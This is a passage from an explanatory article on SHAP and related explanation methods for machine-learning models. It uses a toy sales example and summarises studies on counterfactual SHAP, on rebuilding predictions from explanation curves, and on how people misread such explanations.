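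Rescaling by the distance from the mean is practical only for models that are close to linear. It doesn't distinguish the first two sunshine models, because they have the same SHAP value. Close to the mean, it also divides by a number near zero, which magnifies small errors in the SHAP value.

A third response is to keep Shapley's formula and change the background data. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* compares a rejected applicant with similar applicants whom the model accepts. It also reports a direction for each feature, which is upwards if the accepted applicants' average value is higher than the rejected applicant's. If the seller treats days C and D as the good days, the SHAP values for day B become −7 for sunshine and −3.5 for events, and both directions are upwards. The directions come only from comparing feature values, so they would be the same whatever the SHAP values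 were.

They also point towards the comparison cases, not along the slope at the observation. In the second sunshine model, the only good day has three hours of sun, so the direction for sunshine is upwards. Two more hours would raise day B's prediction from 1 to 14 boxes, but one more hour would lower it to zero.

The paper tests the method on two lending datasets and one of wine quality, using boosted tree models and the 100 nearest accepted cases as background data. It simulates users who change the features with the highest SHAP values in the reported direction until the decision flips, and measures the size of the changes in percentiles of each feature. On all three datasets, the counterfactual version led to a smaller total change more often than SHAP with the usual background data. But the usual versions report no directions, so the test gave them one direction per feature for the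 whole dataset, based on the feature's correlation with the outcome. Some of the counterfactual version's advantage may therefore come from having a separate direction for each case.

Two related methods apply Shapley values to a change the user has already specified. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) divides the difference between two predictions among the features that changed. Unlike the ordinary Shapley formula, it doesn't always split interactions equally. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) notes that the features with the highest scores aren't necessarily the ones to change. Its method uses Shapley values to select the most useful changes from a finished counterfactual explanation. In tests with four datasets and twelve models, 26–45% of the original changes were enough to reach the same result.

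The seller couldn't use the new coalition values that Létoffé and colleagues propose to find out whether more sun raises or lowers sales. These values depend on whether a prediction stays the same, within a chosen tolerance, so a rise and a fall both count as a change.

### Rebuilding a model's predictions

SHAP does much better when the task is to reproduce predictions. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, argue that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, someone should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They compare PD, ALE, SHAP and LIME as follows:

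1. Compute a centred curve for every feature from the training data. For SHAP, this means averaging the SHAP values within about 20 intervals of the feature. For LIME, multiply each slope by the feature's distance from its mean first, then average in the same way.
2. Take an observation from outside the training data and read the height of each curve at its feature values.
3. Add these heights to the average prediction, and compare the sum with the model's own prediction.

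The test uses the heights of the curves instead of the sum of an observation's own SHAP values. That sum always equals the difference between the observation's prediction and the average prediction, so even made-up values that added up to the difference would get a perfect score.

The seller has data for only four days, so the example below uses the same days to compute the curves and to test them. The last column shows how much the rebuilt prediction for day B rises with a second hour of sun.

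| Source | Day A | Day B | Day C | Day D | One more hour on day B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0 | 1 | 8 | 15 | +3 |
| PD | −0.5 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 14.5 | +4 |
| ALE | −0.5 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 15.5 | +5 |
| SHAP | −0.25 | 1.25 | 8.25 | 14.75 | +4 |

SHAP is off by a quarter of a box on every day, and PD and ALE by half a box. Selbæk and Hammer found the same order on 13 real datasets with four types of model. The average R² between the rebuilt and actual predictions was 0.80 for SHAP, 0.71 for ALE, 0.70 for PD and 0.54 for LIME. SHAP scored higher than PD on 12 of the 13 datasets, while the difference between PD and ALE was too small to be conclusive. LIME scored lowest partly because its penalty shrinks the coefficients. When the researchers refitted the scale of each curve, the average R² rose to 0.76 for LIME, 0.82 for SHAP, and 0.81 for both PD and ALE.

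The ranking of the methods depends on whether the features are correlated. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, the sum of the PD curves is the best possible summary of the model among those that treat each feature separately. SHAP was slightly worse than PD in each of five simulations with independent features, by 0.005 on average.

When features are correlated, SHAP's averaging step can improve its results. The average at two hours of sunshine uses only days that had two hours, and in the seller's data these days also had an event. The curve therefore includes some of the extra sales that usually come with sunny days. The researchers checked whether averaging alone explained the result by applying it directly to the models' predictions, without SHAP values. These curves did worse than those from PD, ALE and SHAP.

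A method can do well at this task and still do badly on questions about a change. In the table, SHAP fits the four days best but still overstates the effect of another hour of sun on day B by a full box. The method adds up one curve per feature, so the predicted effect of sunshine is the same with or without an event. An FME gives the exact change but no curve for predicting a new day. SHAP can come first here and get near-random results in the experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues because rebuilding predictions tests whether a method gets heights right over the whole dataset, while their experiments test whether it gets the direction right near one observation.

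Selbæk and Hammer also tested whether common measures of explanation quality give worse scores to bad explanations. They damaged the curves by adding noise or by shuffling their heights. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the effects but assigns them to the wrong feature values. On their own measure, the undamaged version scored better 97% of the time, about as often as on the best of the five established measures. On the infidelity measure, the shuffled curves scored better in about two thirds of cases. On complexity and sparseness, which give better scores to explanations that concentrate on few features, the damaged version usually scored better at every level of damage. A good score on such a measure is therefore poor evidence that an explanation describes the model correctly.

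### How people read the explanations

A rebuilt predictor uses every curve as intended, but people may not. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants saw a SHAP explanation, a counterfactual explanation and ICE curves for individual applicants. They generally understood what each one showed, but when asked about something it didn't show, they often answered with a plausible rule they had made up. Some took the shape of an ICE curve as a measure of the feature's importance. Readers of SHAP values can mistake the sign of a contribution for advice on whether to raise or lower the feature.

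Giving the participants more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, didn't reliably correct these mistakes. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that points out what the current explanation can't show, and why, before offering a suitable one. In an online study with 316 people, this chatbot made participants significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions from both SHAP values and ICE curves.

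*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tests how well a judge can use SHAP values to predict how a forecast will respond to changes in the features. The judge saw an observation's features and SHAP values, and had to say whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same after changes to the three features with the largest SHAP values. The judge was right 53% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing and 47% for always answering "rise" (the forecast rose in 28 of the 60 cases). With a written explanation added, the judge was right 58% of the time, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

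Clear instructions help people read these plots but don't prevent every error. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* includes a study of 25 people, from novices to experts, who read plots with several curves per feature, where conditions on the other features determined which curve applied. After learning how to choose the right curve and how to work out a change when an interaction makes the prediction jump, they answered 83% of the warm-up questions correctly.
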